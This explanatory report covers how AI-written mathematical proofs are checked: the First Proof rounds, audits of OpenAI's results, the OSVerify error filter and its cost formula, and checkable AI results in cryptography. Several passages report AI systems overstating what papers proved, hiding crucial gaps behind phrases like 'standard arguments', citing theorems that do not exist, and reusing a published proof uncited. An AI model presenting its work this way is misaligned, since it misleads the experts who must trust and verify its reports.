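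The precautions mostly worked, but a short sketch of one proof had been on its author's home page, and a published proof turned out to be nearly identical to the answer to another question. The models the team tested still failed to fill in the details of the sketch.

The First Proof team set no grading scheme. Anyone could post an attempt, and the verdicts came from the mathematicians who wrote the questions and from others who chose to read the attempts. On February 14, OpenAI posted answers to all ten questions and said it thought six were probably correct. Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had already found possible gaps in at least one of the six (*First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, 2026). On February 20, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it now believed its answer to question 2 was wrong, crediting commentary by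 the First Proof team and further analysis by the community. Experts had given OpenAI feedback on some of its answers, but the company does not say whether anyone outside it had read its answer to question 2 before it was posted.

By March, the consensus was that five of OpenAI's answers and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that the two companies together had at least partly solved as many as eight of the ten problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, said that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would overstate what a paper proved or bury a crucial mistake in a long calculation. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some of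 the solutions nearly impossible to check.

### How the authors found the errors

The people who wrote the questions also tested public models themselves and published comments on the attempts. Several of them found a reason why an attempt's whole approach had to fail before they found the false step, as the reviewers of Deolalikar's manuscript did in 2010.

Question 2, by Paul Nelson, asks whether a single function *W* works for every member of a large family. Some attempts used a different *W* for each member, which is a much easier problem. The best attempt avoided this mistake and reduced the question to showing that a certain integral is not zero. The plan was then to make the quantity inside the integral constant. Nelson looked at the simplest case, where that quantity usually varies, so the plan could not work in general. To locate the error, he looked for the first claim that was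 stronger than the truth, and found a supposedly standard result asserting a condition that never holds.

Shmuel Weinberger, who wrote question 7, noticed that the AI proofs relied on only two properties of the spaces in question. A construction by the mathematician Fowler has both properties, but the conclusion is false for it, so any proof that relies only on those properties must fail.

In question 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, the AI attempts smoothed a surface made of flat pieces, first near its corners and edges and then everywhere. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap because the attempts never checked that the local adjustments were compatible. Careful reading showed that one attempt assumed the neighborhoods of the edges and of the corners could be kept apart, which is impossible because edges end at corners. This gap could be repaired, but only with long calculations.

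Unlike most reviewers, these authors had already solved the problems and knew where the difficulty was. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a "highly concealed" fatal error in a Google answer to question 7. An AI reviewer is likely to object instead to an assumption that mathematicians in this area routinely leave unstated. An expert would recognize that objection as a false alarm.

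### A second round with appointed referees

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organizers collected ten new unpublished problems and ran four AI systems themselves, so nobody could help the models. One system failed to answer one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 answers.

Thirty specialists reviewed the answers, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. Each answer received at least two reports. The organizers had replaced the systems' names with animal names, so the referees did not know which system had produced each answer. This process was closer to journal refereeing than to distributed expert review, but much faster. The organizers published the decisions and the reports on June 10, six days after the meeting began.

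| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. By this standard, 17 of the 39 answers passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. Momus had technical faults during its run, so its result may understate what it can do.

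The organizers told referees to treat an error or gap as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. This test is clearer than asking whether a gap is "serious", but it still takes judgment, and Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* calls the threshold "somewhat murky". The referees debated whether one answer deserved rejection or major revisions because it relied on a "fact" attributed to the literature. They found no proof there, but they thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time working out how someone might prove it.

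The referees described a pattern that other reviewers can look for. The AI answers often proved routine steps in great detail and then skimmed over the hardest one, sometimes with the words "standard arguments" or a citation that did not support the claim. In one case, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. In a subtler error, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions can exist but together have probability zero. The proof needed the stronger version, and the referees thought a non-expert would have had difficulty finding the mistake.

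A human referee who goes straight to the hard part of a paper, as many do, would therefore catch many of these errors, and checking the citations would catch more. But care and detail are a poor reason to trust a passage here, since an AI answer can be careful and detailed everywhere except at the crucial step.

Some correct answers also had citation problems. Three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius bands by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof for a similar problem. Two did not cite his paper, though one of those two reused its terms and labels, in places line by line. The organizers passed these answers because the mathematics was correct, but a journal would probably have rejected at least one of them.

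Checking the answers cost far more than producing them. If all thirty referees worked for two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per answer, while ChatGPT produced each answer for less than $12.

### Private review of the unit-distance result

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI released its counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture together with a paper by nine leading mathematicians who had read the proof in private. They commented on whether it was correct and how much it mattered, and presented a shorter version of their own. This gave readers an expert verdict on the day of the announcement, which was useful because most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true.

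Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, called the construction "intimidating". Timothy Gowers wrote that if a journal had asked him for a quick opinion on such a paper by a human author, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". Such opinions are mainly about importance. The better evidence that the proof was correct is that people simplified it and a computer later checked a formal version. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

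OpenAI chose the nine experts and decided when to publish. Outsiders could not tell how long the review had taken or whether earlier drafts had failed it. In July Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for a job at OpenAI. This shows why readers might want more than the opinion of experts a company has picked, though it is no reason to doubt the result, which others have since confirmed.

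### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results, in fields from geometry to quantum information. These are separate from the eleven OpenAI preprints that the checking tool OSVerify examined. An internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with its help, and the model then formalized the main results in Lean. Reviewers still had to judge whether the formal statements matched the written theorems and whether the written arguments were correct.

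Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki organized a project to review the manuscript, which has one chapter for each result. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), they assessed the 18 reviews that the project had collected by August 27. They acknowledge that the audit is not independent, because they ran the project and had written some of its material.

The reviews found no substantive error in a main result that was confirmed on further checking. This is weaker than verifying all ten proofs. Three chapters had only one review each, and the 18 reviews did not come from 18 independent reviewers. Some reviewers worked through lemmas and constants, while others looked mostly at the structure or the exposition. A reviewer of the first chapter, for example, recalculated its central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

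The least settled argument is in Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits how large a convex shape can be if its center of mass is the only whole-number point inside it. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found an error, so the written proof may have gaps or may only need more explanation. The Lean proof makes it less likely that the theorem is false, but that proof may not follow the written argument.

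The review of Chapter 6 raised a false alarm. One condition in the manuscript concerned the probability of failure, written as the probability of *W* with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to concern the probability of success. The resulting objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which might even have had a counterexample, but it did not apply to the manuscript. The Sienickis, who had worked on this review themselves, withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page. Reviewers who give a paper to software need to check any objection against the original before publishing it, especially when it depends on a single symbol.

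### Proving the result again

Another way to check a theorem is to prove it differently. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, a researcher named Song strengthened the result in Chapter 7, on finding the point of a regular grid in *n* dimensions that is closest to a given target. OpenAI's model had shown that it is hard even to find a point whose distance is within a factor of *n*^(1/400) of the smallest possible. Song raised this factor to nearly *n*^(1/8). For *n* = 1,000,000, the two factors are about 1.04 and 5.6. Getting within a factor of 1.04 is at least as hard as getting within 5.6, so Song's theorem implies the earlier one as long as both use the same definitions and assumptions. In that case, the earlier result would stand even if OpenAI's proof contained an error.

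Other follow-up work confirms less. Chapter 4 disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which says that certain groups can be recovered from algebraic objects built out of them. A mathematician named Zhou found two different groups that give the same object, which is enough to disprove the conjecture but does not confirm OpenAI's theorem, which provides infinitely many such groups. A paper by Liu on Ehrhart's conjecture describes when the volume limit is reached exactly but does not prove the limit, so it does not resolve the doubts about Chapter 8. Zhou and Liu worked independently of OpenAI's project, but both used AI models.

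The fastest example came in October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, or at least *c*ⁿ steps for some fixed *c* greater than 1. The model found a faster algorithm. This does not show that P = NP, because a running time such as 2^√*n* grows more slowly than any *c*ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

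OpenAI had also released a Lean proof, so few people needed the new proofs to be convinced that the hypothesis was false. But someone who simplifies a proof has to understand which parts of it are essential, and everyone else then has less to read. The simpler proofs could have repeated a mistake from the original if they used the same lemmas, so a proof by people who have not seen the original is stronger evidence.

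### Invited and open review compared

| Claim | Form of release | Reviewers | Time to verdict | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten Erdős problems (October 2025) | Social media post | Thomas Bloom | Under a week | Valid proofs, all already published |
| Problem 333 (December 2025) | Forum post | Users of the Erdős site | Hours | Erdős had settled it in 1977 |
| Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems (December 2025) | Paper, after private review | Google's team and outside experts | About two months | 137 of 200 wrong, 4 apparently new |
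| OpenAI's answer to First Proof question 2 (February 2026) | Public document | Authors of the questions and volunteers | 6 days | Wrong |
| Unit-distance counterexample (May 2026) | Paper with expert commentary | Nine invited mathematicians | Before release | Correct |
| First Proof, second round (June 2026) | Anonymous answers to referees | 30 appointed specialists | 6 days | 17 of 39 passed |
| OpenAI's ten results (August 2026) | Manuscript and Lean code | Contributors to the Sienicki project | 26 days to the audited reviews | No surviving confirmed error, one argument not fully checked |
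| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (October 2026) | AI-written proof and Lean code | Researchers who found simpler proofs | Days | Confirmed |

Open review has usually been fast when the claim was famous or someone already knew the answer. The user who corrected Barreto only had to point to a paper. Invited review looks faster because the verdict arrives with the announcement, which hides the time spent beforehand. Invited review can also delay useful information, as when Google knew about the 1977 solution to Problem 333 and Barreto did not.

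Open review is more independent, since a company cannot choose who reads its proof or hold back an unfavorable opinion. But the volunteers can have their own interests, and the Sienicki audit shows that the person who organizes a review may also judge it. The organizers of First Proof's second round addressed this by hiding the names of the systems and publishing every report. They accepted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI, but did not use that money to pay the people who made the final decisions.

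The appointed referees also covered the material most evenly. Every answer got at least two reports, including the dull and obviously wrong ones, because the organizers recruited three specialists for each problem and gave each referee some research funding. Volunteers gave one of OpenAI's ten chapters three reviews and others only one.

This kind of review is hard to do for more than a few dozen short answers. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026. Even if none were longer than the First Proof answers, which ran to at most 12 pages, the same thirty referees would need 37 full days to review them at the same speed.

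## Filtering AI output to save expert time

First Proof's referees needed about 12 hours per answer. By contrast, most of the results in the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026, each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

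Experts cannot read everything, so they need a way to choose what to read. One option is to first screen the output with an AI reviewer, a language model that looks for errors in arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. It will reject some correct proofs and pass some wrong ones, and its value depends on how often it does each.

### Who should check a released proof?

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a shortcut leaves for later. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, applies the idea to AI companies that publish solutions to open problems. He argues that mathematicians who work on a list of open problems benefit from other people's guidance about what is worth studying, and in return have an obligation to try to help others understand the solution. Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska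 eventually solved, and he considers her proof a gain for everyone because it led to new work that others could join.

AI solutions often lack that benefit. Cohn calls many of them "math slop", meaning that they are cryptic and full of unnecessary calculation, even when they are correct and contain new ideas. Human proofs often go through a similar stage, but their authors try to clean them up. Cleaning up someone else's proof is unpleasant work that earns little credit. A company that releases solutions without verifying them leaves other people even more work.

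Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 article on proofs as a social process, are much harsher. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that human attention is limited, and that a flood of unexamined papers guarantees that mathematicians will fail to separate the good ones from the rest.

Mathematicians have also tried to agree on rules. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which makes demands about disclosure and responsibility, took less than a year to draw up (Collas, 2026). Jim Portegies presented it at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians (Silicon Reckoner, *Mathematics is not rational, really!*). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) similarly advises individual authors to disclose AI use, specify which parts AI wrote, and take responsibility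 for the correctness of the whole paper.

The October release shows how hard that last demand is to meet. As Liu describes it, OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 722 papers form 372 families of related results. They name no human authors, and about half were unverified when they appeared. Within days, three had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen revised. So readers find errors quickly in at least some of the papers, but these 17 aren't enough to estimate an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the others had been read.

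There are also good reasons to release results early. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and that the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians. They had been discussing how to inform other mathematicians so the field could prepare.

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries, and that mathematicians should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind responds to a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists on AI in mathematics. He concedes that it may take "a village of mathematicians"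 to interpret an AI system's results, but points out that some human proofs need this too.

These arguments support publishing, but Cohn's complaint is mainly about who does the work afterwards. A company could publish early and still do more of that work itself, starting with checking its own papers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes some steps in this direction. The company consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set up procedures for revising and citing the papers, and promised better exposition in future releases. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao suggests keeping rough AI proofs in separate libraries, where people can choose some to refine, instead of forcing them into journal-paper form.

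### The cost of finding one valid proof

Suppose a filter decides which proofs experts will read. Its *false rejection rate* is the share of valid proofs that it rejects, and its *true rejection rate* is the share of invalid proofs that it rejects. Papers usually call these the false negative rate (FNR) and the true negative rate (TNR).

If 5% of 2,000 AI-written proofs are valid, there are 100 valid proofs and 1,900 invalid ones. Without a filter, experts do 2,000 reviews to find the 100 valid proofs, or 20 reviews for each. A filter that rejects 5% of valid proofs (its FNR) and 58% of invalid ones (its TNR) would let through 95 of the valid proofs and 798 (42%) of the invalid ones. Experts would then do 893 reviews to find 95 valid proofs, or 9.4 for each.

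In general, let *p* be the share of proofs that are valid. Out of *N* proofs, the filter passes *Np*(1 − FNR) valid ones and *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) invalid ones. Dividing the total by the number of valid ones gives the reviews needed for each valid proof kept:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

The 1 in the formula is the review of the valid proof, and the rest is time spent on invalid proofs. The formula comes from *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to set a target for filters. The table applies it to filters with an FNR of 5%.

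| Share of proofs that are valid | No filter | TNR of 35.9% | TNR of 58.0% | TNR of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 reviews | 67.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 20 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A filter saves the most work when valid proofs are rare. If each review takes 12 hours, reducing the number of reviews per valid proof from 20 to 9.4 saves about 127 hours for each valid proof. The real saving would probably be smaller, because experts can often reject a bad proof faster than they can confirm a good one.

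Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a filter. If 5% of proofs are valid, a program that rejects everything is 95% accurate but finds no valid proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit, such as 5%, on the false negative rate (the share of valid proofs rejected) and look for the filter with the highest true negative rate (the share of invalid proofs rejected) within that limit.

The reciprocal of the formula gives the share of passed proofs that are valid. For the filter that needs 9.4 reviews per valid proof, that share is about 11%. This is twice the share among unfiltered proofs, but a proof that passes is still probably wrong. Google's test on the Erdős problems had a similar result, with about 15 reviews for each correct answer to the intended problem and 50 for each apparently new one.

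### How OSVerify looks for errors

OSVerify, the filter that Nie and colleagues built at Stanford, separates the search for possible errors from the decision about whether they matter. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the written proof into two parts at a suitable place, then splits each part again. With the original, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces of different sizes.
2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the proof. It can see the whole proof while it does this.
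3. The program merges identical objections.
4. A second model call, the validator, examines one objection at a time. It classifies the objection as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgment 16 times.
5. The objection with the most "substantial" votes determines the proof's score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

In the false proof that 2 equals 1, the first model might object that step 5 divides by *a* − *b*, which is zero, and that step 7 divides by *b*, which could be zero. The validator should confirm the first objection but dismiss the second, because step 1 specifies that *b* is not zero. One confirmed objection is enough to reject the proof.

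The instructions tell the first model to report a gap only if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. They specifically mention the use of words like "clearly" and "by symmetry" to cover a difficult step. First Proof's referees found the same problem in AI proofs, which often skimmed over the hardest part.

Dividing the work helps because judging a named error requires answering only one question, whereas finding an error requires searching the whole proof. An AI reviewer that must do both at once may also reject a valid proof because of something harmless. To test this, Nie and colleagues had the same model judge whole proofs and individual objections. It ranked an invalid proof as worse than a valid one 68% of the time, and a substantial objection above a minor or unfounded one 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

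That comparison probably overstates the advantage. Experts labeled the proofs, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the objections. The 90% therefore measures agreement between two OpenAI models, which could make the same mistakes. Some of the objections may also have been easy to dismiss.

### Results on three sets of proofs

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on proofs whose correctness people had already judged. They used fairly weak models, mainly OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve. The reviewer could not see reference solutions or use a proof assistant.

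Putnam100 contains solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to competition problems, which experts labeled step by step. FirstProof-Eval contains 94 answers to the twenty questions from both rounds of First Proof. People wrote 17 of these answers, and AI systems wrote most or all of the rest.

This table shows the TNR of each method when its FNR is at most 5%.

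| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and invalid proofs | 50 and 58 | 37 and 163 | 35 and 59 |
| One AI judgment of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 AI judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A 0% means the method rejected too many valid proofs, so it could stay within the limit only by passing every proof. The single judgment scored 0% on two of the three sets. Asking for several judgments and rejecting a proof if any was negative also failed on those two sets, even with a limit of 10%, because each extra judgment was another chance to reject a valid proof.

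The FirstProof-Eval results matter most here because its problems come from research. OSVerify let through 42% of the invalid answers, compared with 64% for voting. If 5% of answers were valid, experts would need 13.8 reviews per valid answer with voting, 9.4 with OSVerify, and 8.5 with the trained validator.

The samples are small. With 35 valid answers, a 5% limit allows one wrong rejection, but that result is also compatible with a true rate as high as about 15%, which would mean losing three times as many valid proofs as intended. This would hardly affect the result of the cost formula, since the number of reviews would rise only from 9.4 to 10.4. The 94 answers are also not independent, because they address only 20 problems.

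Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same proofs they reported results on. Someone filtering new proofs cannot do this, because they don't yet know which ones are valid. In a fairer test, the team set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions, then applied it to Putnam100. OSVerify rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions (78%) and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting, with a threshold set in the same way, rejected nothing. So OSVerify's advantage on competition problems does not depend on knowing beforehand which of the tested solutions are valid. The team did not run this test on research proofs, where a hundred valid examples are much harder to collect.

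Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its valid solutions are the official ones, while AI models wrote all the invalid ones. A reviewer could therefore do well partly by recognizing the style of an official solution. The trained validator had the most opportunity to learn this, since 774 of the 903 harmless objections in its training data were to valid Putnam solutions. Training raised the TNR by 19 percentage points on Putnam100 but by only 4 on FirstProof-Eval, and lowered it slightly on Hard2Verify, where AI models wrote both the valid and invalid solutions. Nie and colleagues explain the Hard2Verify result differently. They think the untrained validator already confirmed nearly every real error the first model proposed, so training had little left to improve.

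Even the answer keys contain errors. Experts had marked 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions as valid, but Nie and colleagues reexamined them and found five that were wrong, and a human expert agreed. One of the five claimed that if a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles under a certain condition, every cut must run all the way across. A counterexample is a square cut into a top and a bottom half, with only the bottom half then cut vertically. If the team had not corrected these labels, a filter that rejected all five solutions would have appeared to have an FNR of at least 12%.

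OSVerify uses more computing than a single judgment, about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify. It also beat voting when both used the same number of tokens, so the extra computing does not explain its advantage. The computing costs little compared with 12 hours of an expert's time, so a company could easily run such a filter before releasing hundreds of papers.

### Errors in research papers

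Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger models on eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions held after revision.

This is good evidence that OSVerify can find errors that OpenAI's own checks missed, but weaker evidence that it is a good filter. Rejecting every paper in which OSVerify found a mistake would have discarded all eleven results, even though their main conclusions were right. For papers like these, sending the author the list of errors is more useful than rejecting the paper. Nie and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms the experts had to read along with the real mistakes.

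Another case involves the Manin constant conjecture, a problem about elliptic curves that had been open for more than fifty years. Liu and two coauthors wrote an AI-assisted proof and had some of the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI check an early draft twelve times. None of the checks found an error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested corrections in the three places it affected. This suggests that how a review is organized can matter more than the strength of the model. If each of the twelve checks had had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been only 7%.

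Liu describes a clearer case of filtering. The mathematician Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two constructions in representation theory agree. Another AI system reviewed the draft, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated it. An expert reading either version would have spent time on an invalid proof.

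OSVerify's developers chose these examples, and Liu worked on both OSVerify and the Manin constant paper, so cases where it missed an error or wasted an expert's time would be less likely to appear. A test by people outside the team, with every result published, would be more convincing. First Proof's second round was a test of this kind for systems that write proofs.

### Checking a proof in blocks

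A related method, pseudo-formalization, breaks a written proof into self-contained blocks and has a language model check each one. The blocks resemble the lemmas in a Lean blueprint, but no kernel checks them. Nie and colleagues tested pseudo-formalization with voting on Hard2Verify and report a true negative rate of 89.6% at a false negative rate of 5%. They report a true negative rate of 84.7% for OSVerify on the same set with the same model.

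Pseudo-formalization did worse under a stricter limit on rejecting valid solutions. When the filter could not reject any, voting on its results rejected no invalid solutions either. A reviewer who sees only one block may object to something that another part of the proof explains, and one such false alarm would exceed a limit of zero. When Nie and colleagues passed the objections to OSVerify's validator, which sees the whole solution, the TNR at a zero FNR rose to 92.6%. At a 5% limit, the combination reached 94.4%, the best result on this set. The two methods work better together, at least on competition problems.

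### When reviewer and author share a blind spot

When an AI produces a promising argument, Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris, asks two or three other models what is wrong with it and then reads it himself. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he finds that their objections often save time, but he does not treat their agreement as conclusive because the models' errors are not independent.

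The voting results show the same problem within a single model. Increasing the number of judgments from 16 to 64 changed the TNR on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7%, and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. More votes give a better estimate of the model's usual verdict, but they don't correct its consistent mistakes. Groups of human readers have the same limit when they share an assumption.

OSVerify reduces this problem by having the model check smaller pieces, but it normally uses the same model to propose and to validate errors. If that model wrongly accepts a false lemma, it may never flag the lemma, and would probably reject the objection if another reviewer raised it. If 20% of invalid proofs contained only errors of this kind, the TNR could never exceed 80%. With 5% of proofs valid and an FNR of 5%, experts would then need at least five reviews for each valid proof, however much computing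 the filter used.

The blind spot matters even more when the model that wrote the proof shares it, because the reviewing model is then likely to miss the same mistakes. In the eleven preprints, OSVerify found mistakes made by one OpenAI model while running on another, so the overlap was not complete. But nobody has measured how many mistakes both missed.

AI systems that write proofs often use a reviewer to decide when to stop. If the reviewer rejects a proof, it gives reasons and the system tries again. Liu warns that with a weak reviewer, false lemmas accumulate and ruin the attempt. Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong proof to pass. If 5% of attempts are valid and the reviewer performs as OSVerify did on FirstProof-Eval, the first proof to pass will be valid only about 11% of the time.

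These loops can still produce good results. One system that used OSVerify as its reviewer proved three open statements connected with the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory with other fields, and experts confirmed all three proofs. OSVerify ran on stronger models there, so its TNR may have been much higher than in the benchmark tests. It would be useful to know how many other proofs OSVerify passed during this work and how many of them were wrong.

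### Using formalization as a filter

The cost formula also applies to a different filter, which passes a result only if an AI system can formalize it in Lean. If the formal statement is right, the kernel will not accept an invalid proof, so the TNR is essentially 100%. The formula then gives one review for each valid result, whatever *p* is. That review can be short, because an expert only has to check that the formal statement is right. Kevin Buzzard needed less than five minutes to do this for one counterexample.

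The weakness is the false negative rate, which depends heavily on the field. If a filter had discarded every textbook statement that Rammal and colleagues' agents could not formalize, it would have lost 1% of the statements in real analysis and 60% of those in the course on Lie groups. The rate could be higher for research results that depend on theories missing from Lean's library.

A successful formalization is a very good reason to accept a result, but a failed attempt is weak evidence against it. It makes sense to try formalization first and give the remaining papers to an AI reviewer, whose objections can help experts decide what to read. For the October release, AI reviewers would have received the papers whose main theorems had no Lean proof.

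Neither filter shows whether a result is new or interesting. Experts still have to judge that, which was the slowest part of Google's Erdős test. An AI reviewer can compare an answer with the question it was given, but it may not know what Erdős meant by it. As filters improve, experts will therefore spend a larger share of their time deciding which correct proofs are worth understanding.

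## Carrying the model over to AI research without formal proofs

A kernel cannot confirm that a drug works or that an AI model is safe. In most fields, people have to judge research by its data and methods, and by whether others can repeat it. Distributed expert review has sometimes worked in these fields too. In 2009 chemists on blogs quickly found serious flaws in a paper in a leading chemistry journal. In 2010 the genetics company 23andMe published a detailed critique of a widely reported paper on longevity genes, including an attempt to repeat its result.

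In mathematics this kind of review has worked best under five conditions:

1. Readers can see the whole argument.
2. Experts agree on what would make it correct.
3. If it is wrong, someone can point to an error that others can confirm.
4. The author answers objections.
5. There are more willing experts than claims.

Review slows or stalls when one of these is missing. Mochizuki's 500-page argument is public, for example, but the two sides in the abc dispute cannot agree on whether the alleged error is actually an error.

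AI threatens the fifth condition in every field, because it adds claims much faster than anyone can train experts. If few of the claims are valid, experts must also do many reviews for each good one. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Whether the other four hold depends more on the kind of result.

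### Results that are cheap to check

Some results are easy to confirm even though they are not theorems. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used Claude to find out where the "seeds" of several widely used elliptic curves came from. Many digital signatures rely on these curves. Each seed is a 160-bit number that a hash function scrambles into another number, which fixes part of the curve's equation.

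Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the US National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 but did not justify them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a secret weakness. The most popular explanation was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) says that the person who gave Claude the problem did not mention this theory. Claude found in less than half an hour that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock.

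Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a new program to check the claim. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Start drand48 with the current time in seconds.
2. Take its next 20 bytes as a candidate seed.
3. Hash the seed and work out the curve.
4. If the curve fails the standard's tests, go back to step 2.

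If the generator starts at 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of the curve P-256. Five other starting times give nine more published seeds.

This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million (2²⁶) seconds, and each published seed was among the first 8,192 (2¹³) candidates from its starting time, so a search of that size covers about 2³⁹ numbers. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, the chance of finding a particular one by accident is about 1 in 2¹²¹. Anyone can check the result without trusting Claude's reasoning by running the program and comparing the numbers.

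The explanation is still incomplete, because the procedure also produces valid seeds that the agency never published, about as many as it did publish, and Valsorda found no good reason why the agency skipped them. But this hardly affects the main question of whether the agency could have planted a weakness. The technique that worried people would have involved choosing among about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Even if the agency could pick any second in two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves from each second, it had only about 2³⁰ choices.

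Other AI results in cryptography were much harder to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found on several ciphers and on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Some of these attacks are fast enough to run, so a researcher can choose a secret key at random and see whether the attack recovers it. The attack on AES, a widely used cipher, applies to a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. It needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far too many to collect, so the researchers could check it only by working through the argument.

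| Attack | Claude's time to find it | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | About 60 hours, including tests | Ran it from start to finish |
| 13 of 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices | Not stated | Ran it on random keys, which takes a few hours |
| 7 of 10 rounds of AES | One week | Two researchers studied it for nearly a month |

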